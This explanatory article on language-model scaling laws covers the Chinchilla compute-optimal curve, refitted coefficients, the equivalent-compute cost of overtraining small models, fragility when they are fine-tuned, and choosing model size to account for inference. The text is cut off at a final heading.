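# How overtraining, model-data allocation and data limits break a single compute-to-loss curve

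## What does a single compute-to-loss curve assume?

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, the best-known result is a curve that shows the lowest attainable error for each amount of training compute. Developers use such curves to plan expensive training runs from cheap ones. The curve can also be used to estimate the gap between the models of two developers, one of whom has ten times as many chips as the other, but only if both train under the conditions the curve assumes. Real developers break most of these conditions. They train small models for longer than the curve assumes, repeat text when they run short of it, and train on the outputs of stronger models. Each of these choices can move a run off the curve.

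A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words, and is trained to predict the next one. Its size is usually measured by its number of parameters (N), the adjustable numbers inside it. The training tokens (D) are all the tokens it processes during training. The loss measures prediction error on unseen text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.9 nats per token means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 15 per cent.

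Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, this comes to about six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out how to correct the parameters:

C ≈ 6ND

A compute budget C therefore fixes only the product of model size and the amount of training data, so a developer can use the same C to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text.

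### The Chinchilla law and the frontier curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split. Working at DeepMind, they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, which takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how fast each one shrinks as N and D grow. With α at 0.35, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about a fifth.

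To find the split with the lowest loss, substitute D = C/(6N), so that for a given budget the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term and swells the data term, since every extra parameter leaves less compute for tokens. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, in other words, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for N, and then for D, gives

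N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Put these back into the law and both reducible terms fall with the same power of compute. Their sum is the frontier curve:

L_opt(C) = E + F·(C/6)^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and F = A·G^(−α) + B·G^β is a constant. When α and β are close, γ is about half of either, because size and data have to share each increase in compute. Ten times the compute buys only about three times the parameters and three times the tokens.

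### Gopher and Chinchilla

The law's name comes from the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, about one token per parameter. That was normal at the time. A scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and to add only 1.8 times the tokens. The new fit implied that Gopher was about four times too large for its budget. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, spent the same compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP by the developers' own count. (The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.)

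Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every evaluation. On Wikitext103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 in loss. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly against Gopher's 60.0.

So training compute alone does not determine the loss. But the two runs are an imperfect measure of how much the split matters, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the data mixture. They also warn that using four times as much training text raises the chance that it contained some test passages. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

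### The refitted coefficients

The first published coefficients turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, set aside five outliers with very few tokens per parameter, and fitted the law again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The 2022 coefficients implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla's own ratio of 20 and the paper's other two estimation methods. This happened because the fitting program stopped before it converged and the paper rounded the data exponent enough to bias its predictions. The refit brings the optimum back to about 20, but with wide error bars. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues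 find their fit compatible with any optimum between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla result is robust to ambiguity in its models' parameter counts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper allows three readings of these counts, up to 15.2 per cent apart. All three give nearly the same coefficients and an optimum near 20 training tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by a constant changes the best ratio but keeps it the same at every compute budget. Adding a constant does more harm, because it makes the best ratio rise or fall with compute. The effect is similar to when one researcher counts the embedding table, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and another leaves it out.

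The choice of training runs also affects the fit. If every run in a study uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N. When α and β are also nearly equal, the size term and the data term rise and fall together, so the fit can determine their sum but hardly either term alone. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove this and derive a test that researchers can apply before training anything. Of 24 published designs, 13 fail the test. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passes comfortably, with runs ranging from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, which is a good reason to keep using their data for questions about runs away from the optimum.

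The most serious doubt concerns the form of the law. A plain sum implies that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much text the model has processed. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two grids of training runs, one of their own and one called Farseer, and found that it does depend. Raising the number of parameters and tokens together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. They propose

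L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. Their grids give k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own grid, for runs larger than the fitted ones in both size and data, the extra exponent cuts the average error from 5.2 per cent of the loss to 0.7. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, the coupling is much closer to additive, and the new form predicts about as well as the old one.

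### A follower and a leader

In this example, one developer, the follower, has 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and another, the leader, has 10^26. Both are on the frontier curve with the refitted coefficients. For the follower, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^24 and G is 0.12, and the other values can be calculated from the formulas above.

| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
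| Optimal parameters | 312 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Optimal training tokens | 5.3 trillion | 16.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 17 | 16 |
| Reducible loss | 0.0945 nats | 0.0627 nats |
| Total loss | 1.912 nats | 1.880 nats |

The frontier exponent γ is 0.178, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66, a reduction of about a third. Halving the reducible loss would take about 49 times the compute. The leader's advantage is 0.032 nats, so its model assigns the correct next token a probability about 3 per cent higher than the follower's does, for example 15.3 per cent instead of 14.8.

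All of this extrapolates far beyond the measurements. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses the same reconstructed data, the measurements stop at 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. The follower's optimal model is 19 times the size of the largest one measured, and the leader's is 63 times. The 2022 coefficients would instead put the follower's optimum at about 150 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, and would widen the gap to 0.043 nats.

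The frontier exponent seems to vary less than the optimal split. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both α and β to one third, which makes γ one sixth, and finds that the compute-optimal losses in the Chinchilla and Farseer data agree well with that slope. An exponent of one sixth, applied to the follower's reducible loss, gives a gap of 0.030 instead of 0.032.

The level of the curve is less certain than its slope. When Videau and colleagues predicted the Farseer runs that used the most compute from runs that used little, the additive law missed by 3.5 per cent on average near the optimal ratio. An error of that size on a loss of 1.9 nats would be twice the whole gap, though some of it would affect follower and leader equally and cancel. The floor, E, is also uncertain. On their own grid, its estimate drops from 1.75 to 1.14 nats once they allow coupling, because no run is large enough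 to show where the loss flattens out. Changing E doesn't change a run's measured loss, but it greatly changes the share that counts as reducible. The gap of 0.032 nats is best taken as "a few hundredths of a nat".

### The conditions behind the curve

The derivation assumes an optimal split between parameters and tokens when it takes the minimum loss for a given C. A run at any other ratio of tokens to parameters lies above the curve, including every small model that its developer deliberately trains for a long time. The derivation also assumes fresh text, because D counts each token as if it were new. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs all ended before one epoch (a full pass over the data), so their coefficients don't measure how much training on repeated text improves the loss.

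The formula has no term for a teacher model. The models in those runs learned from the text itself, whereas a student model that learns from a stronger model's predictions gains something that its own training compute doesn't account for. The constraint C = 6ND also counts only training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising the training loss on a fixed training budget. A larger model also needs more compute for every answer, so someone who has to run the finished model for millions of users may sensibly choose a smaller one.

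Finally, the curve assumes a fixed recipe: the architecture, dataset, tokenizer, optimiser and optimiser settings. The five coefficients apply to one recipe, and another recipe has its own curve and its own best ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs, which made short training look worse than it is and tilted their advice towards larger models.

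The best number of tokens per parameter, D/N, is sensitive even when the curve itself is not. *Neural Scaling Universality* sets the exponents of the size and data terms to one third. If the coefficients of those terms are c_N and c_D, the optimum is at D/N = (c_D/c_N)^3. A recipe with a 26 per cent higher c_D/c_N therefore has an optimum at twice as many tokens per parameter.

Differences that large do occur. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, fitted the Chinchilla form to 53 models for each of 11 datasets drawn from two large web collections, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. The optimum was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend as compute grew. At 11 tokens per parameter, the follower's best model would have about 390 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens. The reason for the lower ratio is unsettled. Better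 data is one possible reason, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that higher-quality data lowers the optimum. But in the Apple study, filtered and unfiltered versions of the same collection gave similar ratios, within the uncertainty, so quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the variation in the best ratio of tokens to parameters comes from measuring text in tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best ratio of bytes to parameters stays close to constant across compute budgets and tokenizer compression rates. For the same text and model size, an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter with a tokenizer that averages five bytes per token becomes 25 with one that averages four.

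It is also unclear whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. Videau and colleagues find that it falls with compute on the Farseer runs, while their fit to their own grid implies that it rises. *Neural Scaling Universality* finds that optimal model size on the same Farseer runs grows as the square root of compute, which means a constant ratio. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the additive and coupled laws differ about tenfold in the ratio they recommend, so citing 20 tokens per parameter doesn't settle which ratio a developer should use for a very large run.

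Changing the training recipe can also shift the whole curve sideways. In the Apple study, selecting documents that resemble benchmark questions gave the same average accuracy as unfiltered data with 4.7 times less compute, or about 3 times less when the selection targeted benchmarks other than those used for scoring. The comparison had to use benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable, as easier text gives a lower loss regardless of its training value. Published training losses are therefore a poor guide to which of two developers has the better model, unless both losses were measured on the same text and in the same unit.

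### Equivalent compute

Distances from the curve are hard to judge in hundredths of a nat. It helps to convert them into compute. Take the loss that a run reached, find the point on the frontier curve with the same loss, and read off the compute there. This is the run's equivalent compute, C_eq. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, use the conversion to price bad planning, and call the difference C − C_eq the "deadweight compute loss". Written with reducible losses, the definition is

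C_eq = C·(R_opt(C)/R)^(1/γ)

where R is the reducible loss of the run and R_opt(C) is the reducible loss on the frontier at the compute the run actually used. A run above the curve has an equivalent compute below its real one. A run that lands below the curve, perhaps with a teacher's help, has more.

The refitted law puts Gopher's reducible loss at 0.182 nats. The frontier curve reaches that loss at about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the 5.0 × 10^23 that the 6ND rule assigns to the run. Gopher used the other half because it had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats, and a model on the frontier would need essentially as much compute as Chinchilla used to reach it. This conversion from loss to compute is only as reliable as the fit, and the 2022 coefficients would put Gopher's share at a third instead of a half.

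Because the exponent 1/γ is 5.6, a reducible loss 1 per cent above the frontier means that about 5 per cent of the compute was wasted. But near the optimum, the loss changes very little with the split between model size and data. Czech and colleagues refitted the small runs that Meta had used to plan Llama 3 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They found that a common shortcut, fitting a parabola to the losses at each fixed compute budget, overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. This error wasted only 6.5 per cent of the compute.

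Equal reductions in loss also require unequal increases in compute. For the follower, closing the first half of the 0.032-nat gap takes 2.8 times its original compute budget, and closing the second half multiplies that by another 3.6.

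## How much does it cost to train a small model for too long?

Overtraining a model means training it on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Developers accept the higher loss in exchange for a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a run at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters reaches the same loss as a run at the optimal ratio with 63 per cent of the compute. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, roughly where Meta trained Llama 3 8B, the figure is 18 per cent. Laws fitted to other sets of runs mostly give between 43 and 76 per cent at ten times the optimal ratio, and between 6 and 36 per cent at a hundred times.

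### The law in compute and tokens per parameter

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of training compute C and tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND,

N = (C/6M)^(1/2)

D = (CM/6)^(1/2)

They also assume that the exponents α and β are equal, which is nearly true of the refitted law (0.348 and 0.366). Substituting for N and D, and writing η for α/2, gives

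L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

with a = A·6^η and b = B·6^η. The first term in the bracket comes from the model's finite size. It grows with M, because at a given compute more tokens per parameter means a smaller model. The second term comes from finite training and shrinks as M grows.

The ratio and the compute now sit in separate factors. For the reducible loss R = L − E, taking logarithms gives

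log R = log(a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) − η·log C

If M is fixed, the first term on the right is constant, so reducible loss plotted against compute on log-log axes is a straight line with slope −η. Changing M raises or lowers the line without changing its slope. The optimal ratio gives the lowest line, which is the frontier curve. The horizontal distance between any other ratio's line and the frontier is the same everywhere, so a run at that ratio wastes the same fraction of its compute at 10^20 FLOP as at 10^25.

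If α and β differ, the optimal ratio changes as compute grows, so the line parallel to the frontier comes from training at a fixed multiple of the optimal ratio rather than at a fixed ratio.

### The 104-model test

The lines are also roughly parallel in measured losses. Gadre and colleagues first searched 435 small configurations at 20 tokens per parameter for good settings. They kept four sizes, from 11 to 411 million parameters, and trained them on three web datasets at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Including a few larger models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, they trained 104 models. The slope stayed about the same between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter on all three datasets.

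They then fitted the law to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. They used the fit to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together. The prediction was off by 0.7 per cent on C4, a standard collection of English web text. The error was equally small for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained near the optimal ratio.

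An error of 0.7 per cent is significant here because most of the loss is irreducible. Under the fitted law, this run's loss is about 2.54 nats, of which 0.70 are reducible. The error is therefore about 0.018 nats, which at the fitted exponent of 0.136 is equivalent to changing the compute by about a fifth. Under the same law, training at 640 tokens per parameter instead of 20 raises the loss by about 0.11 nats, so the prediction is accurate enough to show the penalty but not to measure it precisely.

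Another reason for caution is that the law's four coefficients were fitted to only five runs, which leaves little data to spare. The prediction also missed by 15.4 per cent when Gadre and colleagues measured the same 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss on RedPajama, the dataset it was trained on. The loss was lower than predicted, perhaps because the training text contained near-duplicates of test passages.

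The fit also puts the optimum in a doubtful place. The law has its minimum at

M* = (b/a)^(1/(2η))

which comes to between 3.4 and 7.4 tokens per parameter on the three datasets. Yet the actual runs at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all lay close to the frontier, while those at 5 were already too short to reach it. Gadre and colleagues had fitted the law only to runs at 20 or more, and had tuned the training settings only at 20, and they suspect that this explains the conflict. It matters for the penalty. If the optimum for the 1.4-billion-parameter run was 20 tokens per parameter, the formula derived below gives it an equivalent compute of 45 per cent of what it used. If the optimum was 7.4, the figure is 28 per cent.

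### The penalty in compute

At the optimal ratio M*, the two terms in the bracket are equal, and each is √(ab). Now let r be the ratio of a run relative to the optimum, r = M/M*. The size term becomes √(ab)·r^η and the data term √(ab)·r^(−η), so

R = √(ab)·(r^η + r^(−η))·C^(−η)

On the frontier r is 1, and the reducible loss is 2√(ab)·C^(−η). To find the equivalent compute C_eq, set the frontier's reducible loss at C_eq equal to the run's:

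2√(ab)·C_eq^(−η) = √(ab)·(r^η + r^(−η))·C^(−η)

The coefficients cancel, which leaves

C_eq/C = [(r^η + r^(−η))/2]^(−1/η)

When α and β are equal, η is the same number as the frontier exponent γ, which is 0.178 for the refitted Chinchilla law.

For a run at ten times the optimal ratio, 10^0.178 is 1.507 and 10^(−0.178) is 0.664. Their average is 1.085, so the reducible loss is 8.5 per cent above the frontier. Raising 1.085 to the power −1/0.178, or −5.62, gives 0.63. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, the two powers are 2.270 and 0.441, their average is 1.355, and 1.355^(−5.62) is 0.18.

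The follower from the earlier example, with 10^25 FLOP, would have these options:

| | Optimal ratio | 10 times the optimal ratio | 100 times the optimal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 312 billion | 99 billion | 31 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.3 trillion | 17 trillion | 53 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 17 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Reducible loss | 0.0945 nats | 0.103 nats | 0.128 nats |
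| Equivalent compute | 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first tenfold increase in the ratio adds 0.008 nats to the loss, and the second adds another 0.025. Together they raise the follower's loss by about as much as a tenfold budget lowered the leader's. Doubling the optimal ratio wastes only 4 per cent of the compute, and quadrupling it wastes 16 per cent.

The formula is symmetrical, so it applies in the same way to a model that is too large for its data. For Gopher, which had about a seventeenth of the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the result agrees with the earlier calculation from the loss.

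A developer can also keep the loss fixed and use more compute. At ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, matching a frontier model's loss takes 1.6 times its compute (1/0.63). The smaller model has 40 per cent of the parameters and trains on four times as many tokens. At a hundred times the optimal ratio, matching the loss takes 5.5 times the compute, and the smaller model has 23 per cent of the parameters and trains on 23 times as many tokens.

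Longer training can make up for a smaller model only to a point. When the exponents are equal, the size term makes up half of a frontier model's reducible loss. Unlimited fresh text would remove the data term, so a smaller model can match the frontier model's loss only if its size term is at most twice as large. With α at 0.356, the size term doubles when the model shrinks to 14 per cent of its original size. A model smaller than that can't match the frontier model's loss, however much text it trains on.

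### Runs at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Most of the runs behind these laws stop far short of such ratios. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating data. Only the smallest model went to 10,000, and the others stopped at 1,000 or earlier because of the cost.

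The loss and the error on a broad set of benchmarks kept falling at every model size. For ratios from 20 to 500, the lines of loss against compute were nearly parallel, as in Gadre and colleagues' runs. Sardana and colleagues take the absence of a plateau as evidence against Harm de Vries's earlier estimate that the smallest model able to match a compute-optimal one is about 30 per cent of its size. But a steadily falling loss doesn't rule out such a limit. Under the additive law, the loss also keeps falling with more training, yet a model below 14 per cent of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal one.

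The loss fell more slowly than one would expect from ordinary runs. Sardana and colleagues first fitted the Chinchilla form to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. As they added longer runs to the fit, the curves became flatter. For the 150-million-parameter model, the coefficients from the short runs imply that going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.56 nats, while those from all 47 runs imply about 0.34. Even the fit to all 47 runs is poor for the smallest model's longest runs, and Sardana and colleagues conclude that the formula isn't flexible enough to cover small and large models at once.

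The 47 runs also constrain these coefficients only loosely. Between the first fit and the last, the estimated floor E rises from 0.17 to 1.45 nats, and the estimated α rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

A likely reason for the slow progress is that extra tokens lower the loss of a small model by less than they lower the loss of a large one, a coupling between size and data that Videau and colleagues measured. On the held-out, highest-compute Farseer runs with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the additive law, which omits this coupling, missed the loss by 1.9 per cent on average, while the coupled law missed it by 0.4 per cent.

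To see what all this does to the penalty, the formula needs a version for unequal exponents. It is

C_eq/C = [(β·r^(α/2) + α·r^(−β/2))/(α + β)]^(−1/γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

It also holds for the coupled law, with that law's own α and β. The extra exponent k applies equally to the run and to the frontier, so it drops out of the comparison. Only the exponents matter, and the published fits give the following shares of useful compute:

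| Training runs and form of the law | 10 times the optimal ratio | 100 times the optimal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla data, additive (refitted) | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Gadre and colleagues, three datasets, additive | 0.70–0.73 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Sardana and colleagues, at most 100 tokens per parameter, additive | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs, additive | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Farseer, additive | 0.71 | 0.27 |
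| Farseer, coupled | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Videau and colleagues' own grid, additive | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Videau and colleagues' own grid, coupled | 0.43 | 0.06 |

In every pair of rows based on the same set of runs, the fit that handles extreme ratios better gives the larger penalty. Adding the long runs to Sardana and colleagues' fit cuts the share at a hundred times the optimal ratio from 0.59 to 0.36. Allowing coupling on Videau and colleagues' own grid cuts it from 0.20 to 0.06. That grid includes a 134-million-parameter model trained on up to 316 billion tokens, or about 2,400 per parameter, so 0.06 isn't a large extrapolation in the ratio, although the models are small. Coupling is much weaker in the original Chinchilla measurements, so 0.18 is a reasonable figure for that recipe, but it may well be too high for a modern one.

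The rows are not strictly comparable, because r is measured from each fit's own optimum. The exponents also depend on how researchers count parameters, which is a particular problem for small models. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed every model's parameter count in the Chinchilla data by up to 40 million in either direction, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β unchanged, this variation in α moves the share at ten times the optimal ratio from 0.71 to 0.57.

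Anyone who wants a better figure has to train models at many different ratios of tokens to parameters. Kricheli and colleagues tested this with about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3 per cent of comparisons, scaling laws fitted to runs scattered across sizes and token counts predicted held-out losses better than laws fitted to runs at fixed ratios.

### Fine-tuning after overtraining

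Equivalent compute is based on loss, which is a fair guide to the ability of a base model, one that has had only its main training. Gadre and colleagues found that average error on 17 benchmarks follows the C4 loss closely, and they predicted the average error of their 900-billion-token run to within 3.6 per cent. Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict. But developers rarely release only a base model. They fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, selected dataset, for example to make it follow instructions.

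Overtrained models can perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction-following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance was the same as that of the 1.5-trillion-token version, so the second half of the training compute produced no overall improvement after fine-tuning.

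Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The effect depends on the task. When they taught the same model to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on image tasks but worsened its results on some text benchmarks.

OLMo-1B was at its best at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, more than a hundred times the usual optimum, and got worse with further training. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. It might decline later, but the results from these two models give no reason to expect damage at ten times the optimal ratio.

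Springer and colleagues point out a flaw in the OLMo comparison. All the versions came from one training run whose learning rate (the size of the training steps) fell over time, so the later versions had also trained at a lower rate. To remove this difference, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise of a fixed strength to the finished parameters, loss rose more in the models that had trained longer.

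Longer training improves the base model but also makes it more sensitive to any change in its parameters. At first the improvement outweighs the added damage from such changes, but beyond some number of tokens the damage is larger. With stronger noise, this happens after fewer tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate can help. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each model, the decline disappeared on some tasks and remained on others. A low rate protects what the model already knows but may prevent it from learning the new task well.

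They also prove a version of the result for a simple network with two linear layers. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. If noise with variance s² disturbs the parameters afterwards, learning the nth pattern changes the disturbed network's loss by at least

(2d·s² − σ_n)·σ_n

where d is the width of the network and σ_n the strength of the pattern. The network gains σ_n² from knowing the pattern, but it also acquires one more thing for the noise to spoil. Once σ_n falls below 2d·s², further training makes the disturbed network worse. Real language models are far more complicated, so this shows that the effect can arise from ordinary learning, and not where it sets in.

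Later work supports the effect but suggests it is more manageable. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the falling learning rate in pretraining. As the rate falls, the model settles at a sharper minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss quickly, and fine-tuning then makes it forget more. If so, part of the damage comes from the training schedule, which a developer can change without giving up the small model. But the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because all of Springer and colleagues' small runs ended at a rate of zero and the longer ones were still more fragile.

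Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, also find that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. For a model that will make many attempts at each problem, they recommend a small model trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. That recommendation held up after fine-tuning, so greater fragility need not cancel the benefits of overtraining. However, they tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, on simple tasks, so the result provides little evidence about heavy fine-tuning of large models.

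### Low precision

Developers often store a finished model's parameters with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, to make it cheaper to run. This rounding shifts the parameters slightly, much as random noise does. Springer and colleagues' noise experiments therefore suggest that rounding harms an overtrained model more than it harms a model with the same architecture trained for less time. The evidence is indirect, because rounding errors are not random noise of a fixed strength, and the experiments don't show how many bits a given model can lose without much harm. If the effect carries over to rounding, it would affect the very models that developers overtrain to make them cheaper to run. A fair comparison with a larger model would then use both models' loss after rounding, and the overtrained model's equivalent compute would be lower than the formula gives.

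## When is a small, overtrained model the cheaper choice?

A small, overtrained model uses less compute overall when it will process enough text after training that the compute saved on running it (inference) exceeds the extra compute used to train it. For a model with N parameters, inference takes about 2N operations per token and training takes about 6N. If a model will use as much compute for inference over its lifetime as it used for training, the refitted Chinchilla law implies that total compute is lowest at about seven times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Such a model takes 39 per cent more training compute than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but 32 per cent less compute in total.

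### Lifetime compute

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and look for the lowest total compute for training and inference:

6ND + 2N·D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users over its lifetime. A larger model increases both the training and inference terms, while extra training tokens increase only the training term. The more use a developer expects, the more it should favor a smaller model trained on more tokens to reach the loss it wants.

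In one of their examples, a developer wants a model as good as a Chinchilla-style one with 30 billion parameters, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The cheapest model with that loss has 13.6 billion parameters and trains on 2.84 times as much data:

| | Chinchilla-style model | Cheapest over its lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
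| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 326 |
| Training compute | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Inference compute | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Lifetime compute | 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |

The smaller model takes 29 per cent more compute to train than the 30-billion-parameter model but 55 per cent less for inference, which lowers the total by 28 per cent. It needs an extra 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP of training and saves 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP on every token it processes, so it breaks even after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Zhao and Ren (2026) call this point a deployment crossover in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. If users need fewer than about 2.5 trillion tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model would have used less compute in total.

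### How far to overtrain

Sardana and colleagues prove that this problem has no general formula for N and D in terms of the loss and D_inf, and they solve it numerically. But the solution takes a simple form in terms of the ratio of inference compute to training compute:

ρ = 2N·D_inf/(6ND) = D_inf/(3D)

One per cent more parameters raises lifetime compute by 1 per cent. One per cent more training tokens raises it by only 1/(1 + ρ) per cent, because inference costs stay the same. At the optimum, both ways of lowering the loss must give the same return on compute, so

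αA/N^α = (1 + ρ)·βB/D^β

When ρ is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. To see how far inference moves the optimum, let r again be the run's ratio of tokens to parameters relative to the optimum at the same training compute. The size term varies as r^(α/2) and the data term as r^(−β/2), so

r = (1 + ρ)^(2/(α+β))

For the 13.6-billion-parameter model, ρ is 0.75. With the coefficients that Sardana and colleagues used, r comes to 6.1, which agrees with their numerical solution. The refitted Chinchilla law gives these values, with each model compared to a frontier model that has the same loss:

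| Inference compute divided by training compute | Tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum | Parameters | Training compute | Saving in lifetime compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 88% | 1.01 times | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 71% | 1.05 times | 6% |
| 1 | 7 times | 45% | 1.39 times | 32% |
| 3 | 49 times | 27% | 3.4 times | 65% |

The size of the developer's budget doesn't appear in the formula for r. Only the division between training and inference matters.

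The best ratio depends heavily on the exponents, however. When inference and training take equal compute, it is 27 times the optimum under the fit to all 47 of Sardana and colleagues' runs, but roughly three times the optimum under the coupled law on Videau and colleagues' own grid.

The worked example is just as sensitive to the fitted coefficients. Sardana and colleagues used the 2022 Chinchilla coefficients, slightly corrected for rounding. Under the refitted coefficients, the 13.6-billion-parameter model would need 9.3 trillion training tokens to match the larger model's loss, and its lifetime compute would be 17 per cent higher. The model that reaches that loss with the least lifetime compute would have about 20 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, and would save 11 per cent compared with the larger model. Overtraining still saves compute, but a developer who relied on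 the wrong coefficients would choose too small a model and lose money.

### Costs and forecasts

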